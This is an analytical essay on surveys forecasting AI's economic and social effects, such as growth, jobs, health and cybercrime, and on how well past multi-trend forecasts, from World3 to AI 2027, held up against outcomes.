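The table gives the median forecast in each group. The "overall" rows are unconditional forecasts. The growth figures are yearly averages for 2045 to 2049. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Forecast for the United States | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
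|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Labour force participation, rapid progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, overall | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, rapid progress | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

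In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The median economist still expects economic growth two decades later to be below the average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. Economists most often attributed this to AI spreading slowly and unevenly, and their forecasts of AI use fit that explanation. Workers used generative AI in about 3% of their hours in 2024. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects that share to reach 24% in 2030 and 62% in 2050. The measure would miss work that AI does entirely on its own, so it may understate how far AI has spread.

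Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have relied too heavily on past data because the survey displayed it prominently beside the questions. However, the economists' overall forecast for 2025 to 2029 was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts the team compared it with.

The growth forecasts labelled 2030 cover 2025 to 2029, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. The 3.3% growth that economists expect under rapid progress therefore covers a period before the AI described has to exist. That growth can come from an investment boom and earlier AI systems, but hardly from robots that can work in any factory.

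US labor force participation was 62% in February 2026. The median economist expects it to fall by 7 percentage points by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and by 2.8 points if it is slow. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. That is about 11 million of the roughly 270 million American adults, which they round down to 10 million lost jobs. The economists expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050 under rapid progress, so most of these people would have stopped looking for work. AI experts expect 8% unemployment in the same scenario.

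The medians don't show how wide the range of forecast outcomes is. The economists' combined distributions give about a one-in-seven chance that, under rapid AI progress, labor force participation would be below 45% in 2050. Tens of millions of people would then have left the workforce, and a pension system funded by payroll taxes would be in serious financial trouble.

### What the economists disagree about

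The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this with a *variance decomposition*, which measures how much of the spread in a set of forecasts comes from each cause.

They first fitted a probability distribution to each person's percentiles for an outcome, overall and under rapid progress. From these two, they worked out what the person must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios, which they treated as one. They then imagined picking a scenario at random according to the economists' probabilities, picking an economist, and drawing an outcome from that economist's distribution. If *Y* is the outcome, *S* the scenario and *F* the forecaster, the variance of the draws is

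*V(Y) = E[V(Y|S,F)] + E[V(E[Y|S,F]|S)] + E[V(E[Y|S]|F)] + V(E[E[Y|S]|F])*

where *V* is a variance and *E* an average. The rows below follow the order of the four terms.

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2025–2029 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Economists expecting different outcomes in the same scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
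| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Economists giving the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounts for about 50 times as much of the spread in forecasts as disagreement about how likely each scenario is. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Individual economists are also very unsure of their own forecasts, and this uncertainty accounts for most of the spread. In LEAP's early results, Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each account for about half of the variation.

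The method does not fully support the conclusion about AI's effects. Here are three invented pairs of forecasters, each uncertain only about which scenario will happen.

| The pair disagrees about | Growth without and with rapid progress | Chance of rapid progress | Variance from different probabilities | Variance from different expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast AI will improve | Both 2% and 4% | 40% versus 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
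| What AI will do to growth | 2% and 3% versus 2% and 5% | Both 25% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Everything except AI | 1.5% and 3.5% versus 2.5% and 4.5% | Both 25% | 0 | 0.25 |

The forecasters in the last pair agree that rapid progress would add two percentage points to growth. They disagree only about the rest of the economy, perhaps because one worries more about ageing or trade wars, but the method gives them the same result as the pair who disagree about AI's effect. In the real data, about two-thirds of the 16.1% for growth comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, where AI matters less. Much of the 16.1% may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement about the American economy.

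Merging the slow and moderate scenarios causes a smaller problem. Economists differ most about the chance of slow progress; the middle half gave answers between 17% and 60%. After the merge, two economists who expect the same growth in each scenario, but differ on whether progress will be slow or moderate, would seem to disagree about economics. But the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, and a rough calculation suggests that merging them explains less than a tenth of the 16.1%.

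The results suggest that if the economists learned today whether AI progress will be rapid, the variance of their growth forecasts would fall by only about 5% on average. Better forecasts of AI capability in 2030 would therefore leave most of their uncertainty about growth unresolved.

### Health, income and life satisfaction

LEAP covers more aspects of society than the economists' survey. In Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about health, growth and life satisfaction.

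Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects these diseases to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Deaths would fall by about 1.5% a year in the slow case and 5.8% in the rapid one. The faster decline would probably require richer countries and better health systems as well as new treatments.

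The panel's median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 is 85 years with slow AI progress and 95 with rapid progress, gains of 6 and 16 years from 2023. Over the previous 77 years, the era of antibiotics, vaccines and heart surgery, life expectancy rose by about 13 years. The rapid forecast is therefore only slightly above the earlier gain, and the slow forecast is less than half of it. This slowdown is plausible because curing individual diseases of old age adds only a few years each, and reaching 95 would take broad progress against many of them. Some panellists had a simpler argument for higher figures, that Americans could catch up with people in places such as Monaco, who already live much longer.

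Panellists expected rapid AI progress to help rich economies more than poor ones. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, and the median expert expects them to grow by 5% in 2050 under rapid progress. The equivalent forecast for emerging and developing economies, which grew by 4.4% in 2025, is close to 6%. At recent rates, developing economies' output would double relative to that of advanced economies in about 30 years, but at the forecast rates this would take more than 70. Some respondents argued that robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries, depriving poor countries of the usual route out of poverty.

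The panel expects almost none of this to make people more satisfied with their lives. In 2025, people around the world rated their lives an average of 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, and none is above 6.1 in any scenario. Respondents pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 had hardly changed the average. The economists in the earlier survey were slightly more pessimistic about the United States, forecasting 6.5 in 2050 with rapid progress and 6.7 with slow progress.

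The median expert thinks that American chatbot users would want an average of about $450 a month to give up AI in 2026, and $1,500 a month in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of very heavy users raises that average, so the typical user would probably accept much less.

### Authoritarian governments and cybercrime

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the results of Wave 9, from May and June. One question was how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit will class as authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia, and the median expert's overall forecast is that the number will stay about the same. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies in the group will have become authoritarian, for a total of at least four, and a 5% chance that the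 total reaches five.

If eight countries each had an independent 12% chance of becoming authoritarian, the figures would be almost the same, at 25% and 6%. This is odd because respondents who gave high numbers argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. If one technology threatened all eight democracies, several would be more likely to fail together, and the 5% should be closer to the 25%. Medians of whole-number answers are too coarse to settle this, but they are not evidence that the panel expects a wave of democratic failures.

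The question's criterion is also hard to meet, because a government could censor the press and pressure the courts for years before its country's score fell into the authoritarian range.

For cybercrime, the panel forecast the losses that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| AI progress to 2030 | Losses in 2026 | Losses in 2028 | Losses in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
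| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The median forecast for cybercrime losses in 2031 is about 52% higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, but both forecasts imply slower growth than in recent years. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, roughly doubling. From 2025 to 2031, the forecasts imply growth of 22% a year in the rapid scenario and 14% in the slow one. Losses can't double every three years forever, but nothing in the rapid scenario explains why growth should slow now. It includes AI that can match or outdo the best people at both cognitive and physical work, and many respondents argued that AI gives attackers the advantage.

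### Why the gap between scenarios is not the effect of AI

The $24 billion gap in cybercrime losses in 2031, like the ten-year gap in life expectancy, may partly reflect other differences between the two worlds.

In an example with invented numbers, politics over the coming decades is equally likely to be calm or tense. Rapid AI progress has a 30% chance if politics is calm and a 10% chance if it is tense, and it adds exactly four years to life expectancy in both cases.

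| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Calm politics | 84 years | 88 years |
| Tense politics | 80 years | 84 years |

Three-quarters of the futures with rapid progress are calm, compared with 44% of those with slow progress. The conditional forecasts are then

*E(L | rapid) = 0.75 × 88 + 0.25 × 84 = 87*

*E(L | slow) = 0.4375 × 84 + 0.5625 × 80 = 81.75*

AI accounts for only four years of the 5.25-year gap. The other 1.25 years come from calm politics, which improves health and also makes rapid AI progress more likely. If an arms race were the usual cause of rapid progress, the gap would understate AI's benefits.

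In the cybercrime forecasts, panellists answering in May and June 2026 expected losses for that same year to be $6 billion higher if AI progress by 2030 turns out to be rapid. AI capabilities in 2030 cannot cause fraud in 2026, so the panellists presumably treated the scenario as evidence about the present. If progress by 2030 is rapid, criminals probably have better AI already.

Government policy creates a similar difficulty. The median expert in Wave 9 gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Strict limits would make rapid progress less likely, so respondents who imagine the rapid scenario may also imagine governments that did little to control AI. Some of the extra cybercrime and authoritarianism they forecast could come from that lack of control.

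Both groups of researchers acknowledge the problem. The institute says its scenarios only "partially" identify the additional risk from rapid progress. Karger and colleagues warn in a footnote that the participation gap isn't a cleanly identified causal effect of AI capability, but they attribute around 10 million lost jobs to AI in their abstract without that warning.

They also asked respondents to estimate the causal effects of six policies on growth and participation, ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt each one. The median economist thought that a universal basic income of $1,000 a month would lower participation by two points. Without the instruction to ignore circumstances, respondents might have pictured a country that introduced a basic income because its jobs had already disappeared, and attributed the job losses to the policy. A question about AI could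 take the same form by describing two worlds that are identical in 2026 and differ afterwards only in how well AI research goes.

The right kind of forecast depends on the decision. A pension planner who wants to know what to expect if AI advances quickly can use the conditional forecasts as they are, but a government considering whether to slow AI down needs to know which changes AI itself would cause.

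### Medians that may not belong together

The economists forecast that with rapid AI progress, the US economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than in their overall forecast, but median household income would be only 7% higher, at $100,000 instead of about $93,000. They also forecast that the richest tenth would own 80% of the country's wealth under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues suggest that the gains from AI may go disproportionately to the top. That is a reasonable reading, but each figure is a separate median, and the economists who expect the fastest growth may not be the ones who expect the most inequality.

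Some of the median forecasts are consistent with each other. Under rapid AI progress, economists expect output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year around 2050 and total output by 3.5%, which implies that hours worked will shrink by about 0.5% a year. That matches their forecast of falling labor force participation. Nobody has made a similar check between forecasts of, for example, life expectancy and democracy, because no accounting rule connects them.

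A median forecast can also fail to reflect the risk of a disaster. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 15% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, a catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 10% chance of one related to AI. A few weeks later, the same panel's median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years. These answers are consistent because a 15% chance of catastrophe hardly changes a median, though it would lower an average. For example, if life expectancy were 60 after such a catastrophe (an invented figure) and 95 otherwise, the average would be about 90.

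Individual answers would show whether the panellists who expect long lives also expect catastrophes. The institute analysed individual answers for one question, calculating what share of total catastrophe risk each respondent attributed to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

The questions cover each outcome separately, so even a complete file of individual answers would not show how any one panellist thinks the outcomes are linked. An analyst could multiply probabilities within each scenario, as in the earlier example of a health gain and democratic backsliding, but would have to assume that the outcomes are otherwise unrelated. It would be better to ask panellists directly about pairs of outcomes, such as how likely it is that American life expectancy exceeds 90 and at least four of the largest economies are authoritarian. A handful of such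 questions could cover the most important pairs.

### Capability in 2030, outcomes in 2100

The scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not in later decades. Someone forecasting life expectancy in 2100 under slow progress has to guess how AI will develop in the 70 years after 2030, and very capable systems could still arrive in 2035.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming panellists do reach this agreement, the median expert gave a 50% chance that they will do so by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of about 40% by 2050 and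 60% by 2065.

A forecast for slow progress until 2030 may therefore include several decades of AGI before 2100. The ten-year gap in life expectancy would then partly measure the effect of getting AGI earlier rather than later. A reader who takes 85 years as the forecast for a world without advanced AI would underestimate the effect the panel expects AI to have.

Respondents who agree on the scenario may still expect very different later decades. One may think AI levels off after 2030 and another that it becomes superintelligent, and the variance decomposition would count this as disagreement about AI's effects. Different expectations within the same scenario explain 11.6% of the spread in economists' participation forecasts for 2030 and 39.7% for 2050. Some of that increase may come from different assumptions about AI after 2030, which would make Cunningham's argument stronger than it looks.

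One remedy is to describe a whole path for AI up to 2050 or beyond. Another is to ask about outcomes a set time after a milestone, such as life expectancy 30 years after AI first does all of a drug company's research. Using a milestone would also help if the scenarios go out of date. That is a real possibility, because the panel's near-term benchmark forecasts were mostly too low, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

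### Why one survey has 3.5% growth and the other 5%

Under rapid AI progress, the median economist in the 2026 study expects the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year around 2050, while the median LEAP expert in Wave 10 expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year. The two groups made their forecasts months apart. Covering advanced economies rather than only the United States should, if anything, have lowered the LEAP figure, because advanced economies as a group have recently grown a little more slowly than the United States.

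A better explanation is who answered. In February 2026, LEAP's members answered a shortened version of the study's own questions about the United States, which Karger and colleagues compared with their results. These are the median forecasts of yearly growth from 2045 to 2049 under rapid progress:

| Group | Karger and colleagues | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 5.3% | 6.0% |
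| Computer scientists | Not surveyed | 5.5% |
| All experts | 4.0% | 5.0% |

In February, LEAP's experts already expected 5% when asked about the same country and years as the experts in the study. Economists were the most cautious group in both surveys, and they made up 57% of the experts in the study but only 23% in LEAP.

The mix of professions explains only part of the gap, because LEAP's members also gave higher forecasts than people of the same profession in the study. Averaging the professions' medians, weighted by each panel's own mix, gives 5.4% for LEAP and 4.3% for the study. Weighting LEAP's groups as in the study (57% economists and 43% AI experts) gives about 4.9%. Averaging medians is crude, but it suggests that the mix accounts for about half of the gap.

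LEAP collected its answers at or after the end of the study's survey period, so changing opinions might explain some of the remaining difference. But opinions seem to have changed slowly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture. The average among experts who answered both times rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

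Karger and colleagues see little difference between the two sets of economic forecasts, and the middle 50% of economists' answers overlap, ranging from 3.0% to 4.5% in the study and from 3.1% to 5.6% in LEAP. But over 25 years, an economy growing at 5% becomes 43% larger than one growing at 3.5%. Much of the difference between the forecasts comes from how many economists each project recruited. Neither project chose its economists or AI experts for their forecasting record.

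## Testing forecasts of several trends against what happened

Forecasters build a track record by making forecasts that can be shown to be wrong. Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, so researchers also test their methods on past years.

### Hindcasts, held-out data and scores

In a *hindcast*, researchers start a model at a past date, give it only what people knew then, and compare its results with what happened. But the researchers already know what happened and may have chosen rules that reproduce it. They can reduce this problem by using *held-out data*: they estimate the model from part of the record and use the rest, often the latest decade, only to test it.

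A small error means little if the quantity hardly moves. Someone who forecasts that next year's life expectancy will equal this year's is usually wrong by only a few months. Researchers therefore compare a forecast with a naive one, such as "no change" or "the trend continues":

*skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast / average error of the naive forecast)*

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that does no better than the naive forecast scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

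Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the outcomes for 2025 with the forecasts of 421 people. Most of them had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to each median forecast, with "no change" as the naive forecast.

| Quantity | When they forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Skill |
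|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
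| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by 7 points and the one for OSWorld by almost 13, but the OSWorld forecast gets the better score because there was much more change to predict. The forecast of public concern was off by less than 1.4 percentage points, but a forecast of no change would have been far closer. A forecast of no change is easy to beat on AI benchmarks, where results almost always rise, so a forecast that continues the existing trend would be a harder comparison.

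For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The same respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average score is

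*(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26*

which is slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by. Over many questions in ForecastBench, a test for human and AI forecasters, superforecasters averaged 0.096 and the general public 0.121, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable, since easy questions flatter everybody.

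### Why ten hits may count as two

Suppose a model correctly forecasts that five quantities will rise, when each had an even chance of rising. All five forecasts would be right by luck one time in 32 if the quantities are unrelated, but one time in two if they all rise and fall with the economy.

Most cases fall in between. A common approximation for the number of independent results that *n* correlated ones are worth is

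*n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

where *ρ* is the average correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, ten results are worth about 1.8. A model that covers many linked trends can therefore produce a long list of successes from one or two good guesses.

Researchers can test a link between two trends by comparing the forecast errors for each. In the International Futures model, for example, more schooling leads to fewer births. In a hindcast, births should then have fallen further than forecast in the countries where schooling rose faster than forecast. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, researchers would have reason to doubt the link, even if the model got the world averages right.

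### World3 before its turning point

World3, the model used in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), has been tested against what happened more often than most models that forecast several trends together. In its "standard run", growth continues into the twenty-first century, then industrial output, food and finally population fall as natural resources run short.

In *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality*, Graham Turner (2008) compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three scenarios from *The Limits to Growth*. These were the standard run, a scenario in which better technology eases the limits, and one in which people deliberately stabilise population and output. The standard run fitted best, and it still did when Turner later added another decade of data.

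Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared newer data on ten variables with four scenarios. The technology scenario and one that starts with twice the resources now fitted best, ahead of the one that had fitted best in Turner's comparison. Pollution causes a collapse in the doubled-resources scenario, while output declines without a collapse in the technology scenario. The stabilisation scenario fitted worst, but Herrington noted that the differences were often still small and that the scenarios diverge much more after 2020.

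An invented example shows how little such a comparison can settle. Scenario A puts industrial output in 2020 at 100 and scenario B puts it at 103. Statisticians can measure it with a standard error of 5, and they get 101. That result is

*e^((2² − 1²) / (2 × 5²)) = 1.06*

times as likely under A as under B. Someone who began with even odds would now give A a 51.5% chance. If output then falls to 60 by 2040 in A and rises to 130 in B, one measurement in 2040 would be enough, but it would come too late for anyone who wanted to avoid the fall.

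Comparing forecasts with outcomes on ten variables is a weaker test than it seems, because one of them, population, affects several of the others. Some of the variables also can't be observed directly. For example, a researcher estimating what share of the world's resources remains has to assume how much there was to begin with.

In *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters, such as how long industrial capital lasts, until the results matched the historical data better. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, with most peaks higher and a few years later, which shows that the collapse doesn't depend on the exact settings of 1972. But the recalibration doesn't test the forecast, because Nebel and colleagues used the data to choose the settings, and a model built from growth, fixed limits and long delays will tend to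 overshoot at most settings.

Before the predicted peak, a better way to test World3's standard run would be to check its cause of decline. In the model, scarce resources hurt the economy because industry has to use a growing share of its capital to extract them. Researchers can measure that share while output is still rising. If it stays flat, that is strong evidence against the standard run, however well its curves have matched the data so far.

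### Health forecasts

Foreman and colleagues tested IHME's 2018 health forecast by setting aside roughly the last ten years of data, fitting the model to the earlier years, and comparing its forecasts with the death rates that followed. This is a fairer test than World3 has had, but ten years is less than half of the 24 years they went on to forecast. In many poor countries, the test also partly compares one model with another, because governments there don't register most deaths. IHME estimates the missing figures with statistical models that use some of the same information as the forecast, such as income and education.

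The decade they held out also contained nothing like Covid-19. IHME later estimated that global life expectancy fell by 1.6 years between 2019 and 2021. In the 2018 "worse health" scenario, men's life expectancy fell by only 0.4 years by 2040. Life expectancy has since recovered most of the loss, so the forecast for 2040 may still prove accurate, but a range built from past rates of change in smoking, obesity and vaccination did not allow for a new virus.

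Simpler methods have a longer record. Ronald Lee and Timothy Miller (2001) ran the Lee-Carter method as if from many past years and found that it tended to underestimate gains in life expectancy. Because the errors tended to go in the same direction, later forecasters can correct for them if the cause persists.

Uncertainty ranges need testing too. In spring 2020, IHME used a separate model to forecast daily Covid-19 deaths in American states. Roman Marchant and colleagues found that on some days, as many as 70% of states had a next-day death count outside the model's range, when only 5% should have.

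### Turchin's forecast of instability

In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, wrote that the next decade would probably be a period of growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He expected it to peak around 2020. His model combines three pressures:

*political stress = popular discontent × competition within the elite × weakness of the state*

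Turchin estimates three pressures from trends such as stagnant wages, a surplus of graduates who want elite jobs, and rising public debt. He multiplies the pressures together, so a 26% rise in each doubles the result.

Turchin and Andrey Korotayev (2020) assessed the forecast in *The 2010 Structural-Demographic Forecast for the 2010–2020 Decade* and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. Turchin deserves credit for publishing the forecast in 2010, when many people would have disagreed with it.

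This is still only one successful forecast, and only of a direction. The assessment relies on event counts taken largely from newspapers, so changes in coverage could alter the counts even if unrest stayed the same. Protests also spread abroad in the 2010s, including in Cairo, Hong Kong and Santiago, so smartphones or the financial crisis may explain the rise just as well as a surplus of American lawyers. Turchin based the timing on a cycle with three earlier peaks of American political violence, around 1870, 1920 and 1970, but there was no peak around 1820, when the cycle implies there should have been one.

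Zeng, Blank and Schroeder (2025), in *Using AI to model future societal instability*, agree that Donald Trump's presidency and the rise of European populist parties were destabilising. In their own model, instability has a different cause, which is that governments can't raise enough revenue to support ageing populations. They also mention the argument that Western populism goes back to the end of the postwar boom in the 1970s. All of these accounts fit the 2010s, so we can't use that decade to choose between them.

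The next few decades might test both models. Zeng and colleagues expect the greatest strain in China, where the working-age share of the population will fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050, compared with about two points in Sweden and India. A country with frustrated graduates but sound public finances, or the reverse, would be a useful test of both models.

### The AI scores of 2017

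International Futures' AI module is old enough that some of its forecasts can be checked. The table compares forecasts by Scott and colleagues for five of the module's six scores, each out of 10, with the AI systems of 2026. The last column is a judgement.

| Technology | Forecast | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet of Things | 9 by about 2038 | Well short, with smart cities rare and privacy still in dispute |
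| Computer vision | 9 to 10 by about 2040 | Strong, but still easier to fool than people |
| Language | 9 to 10 around 2050 | At or near 10 for widely spoken languages |
| Robotics | 9 to 10 around 2050 | Well short |
| Reasoning | 5 by about 2040 | Far ahead in mathematics and programming, uneven elsewhere |

The language forecast was clearly too low. Chatbots already hold the complex conversations that a score of 10 requires with hundreds of millions of people, more than two decades earlier than forecast. If the language score had grown at a constant percentage rate from 2 in 2015 to 9.5 in 2050, it would be only about 3.3 today.

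Part of the mistake was visible at the time. Scott and colleagues called fully automated transcription "a distant dream", but their list of milestones includes a Microsoft system that reached 94.1% accuracy (5.9% of words wrong) in 2016 on a standard test of recorded phone calls, almost the 95% or so they required for a 10. They also cited the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best entry in 2016 scored 58%. By 2019, language models scored about 90% on such problems.

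The reasoning forecast also looks too slow. At the average growth rate it implies, the score would be about 2 in 2026, but AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The two misses are related. The same kind of neural network, trained on far more data, improved both language and reasoning, but the module gives each technology its own growth rate.

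The module's headline forecast, general AI in about 2040, is harder to grade. Robots and connected cities haven't reached the scores that the published rule requires. But general AI is supposed to arrive at a machine IQ of about 60, and many people would say that chatbots passed that level long ago. A forecast should specify in advance how to settle such disagreements.

None of this counts against the model's projections of population or health, because the AI scores didn't affect them.

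### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* includes many dated figures so that they could be checked later. Lifland said on AXRP that the story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so it is fair to grade its dates as a forecast, although events should run slower than a median forecast about half the time.

Their organisation published the first results in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

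| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Largest training run | Grows substantially | Probably no larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 |

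AI Futures Project estimated a pace for each quantity, where 100% means that the world is moving as fast as the scenario. The pace for coding time horizons was 104% when measured against a central run of the project's timelines model, and 66% when measured against the curve the project first published, which contained an error.

The overall pace was about 65% when averaged over categories and 75% when averaged over individual predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53%. AI Futures Project prefers the lower overall figure because it sees computing power as less central to AI progress than capability. That is reasonable, but the gap between the two figures shows how much a single grade depends on what the forecaster chose to predict.

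The lowest score was for *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts highlighted a figure of 17%, and Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in comments there that they had lowered their estimate of what uplift was in early 2025. Uplift had grown at about the rate they expected, but from a lower starting point. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so the graders were comparing one of their own estimates with another.

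In a later update, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. Some of the increase may come from dropping the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, where *AI 2027* had done badly. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario by then. The biggest error was in public attention to AI, which the scenario expected to grow much more than the chosen survey shows. The forecasters in Epoch AI's comparison made the same mistake. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, and AI Futures Project thinks it would have heard if that had happened. It still considers the scenario about right on how far Chinese AI lags behind. So far, the scenario has done worse on governments and the public than on companies and computers.

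AI Futures Project uses the observed pace to re-date the later events in *AI 2027*. The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI research accelerating from January 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of that speed, the same progress takes 32 months, which moves the acceleration to late 2027. This calculation assumes that events will follow the scenario's course and that only its speed is wrong. One reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* combines two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and then an enormous jump, and that accurate forecasts of the first are little evidence for the second. The newsletter argues that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a slower, messier transition make nearly the same predictions until very advanced AI arrives. Lifland replied that useful evidence will appear before then but will need careful interpretation. World3's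 scenarios were similarly hard to tell apart before 2020.

AI Futures Project now also estimates when AI will fully take over coding at the leading company by separately extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue. The three dates were close together, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. But all three methods use the same model and had their settings chosen by the same people, who admit that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing. The agreement is some evidence for the dates, but weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be.

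A single overall grade can also hide where a model went wrong. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Cotra came close on company spending and the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and Alexander puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement and 200% to a 243-fold one, so this one wrong input made the result 65 times too small.

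### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* has the best evidence on people who forecast several subjects at once. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 can now be checked against what happened.

Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what then happened:

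| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying their probabilities would make them about 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. But one wave of better language models produced all four. If they had to happen together or not at all, the probability of all four would be the lowest probability in each column, and the ratio would be less than 4 to 1. The experts did better, but not by enough to justify ignoring superforecasters' future forecasts about AI.

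Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. A planner who concluded from the AI results that forecasters are too cautious about technology, and so assumed faster progress everywhere, would have made the climate forecasts worse. This matters for a joint forecast in which AI is expected to speed up clean energy, because building industrial plants and writing software may go at very different speeds.

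Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors such rules. The medians of everyone's forecasts were much more accurate than the typical individual's, but they showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule and did not beat the trend rule.

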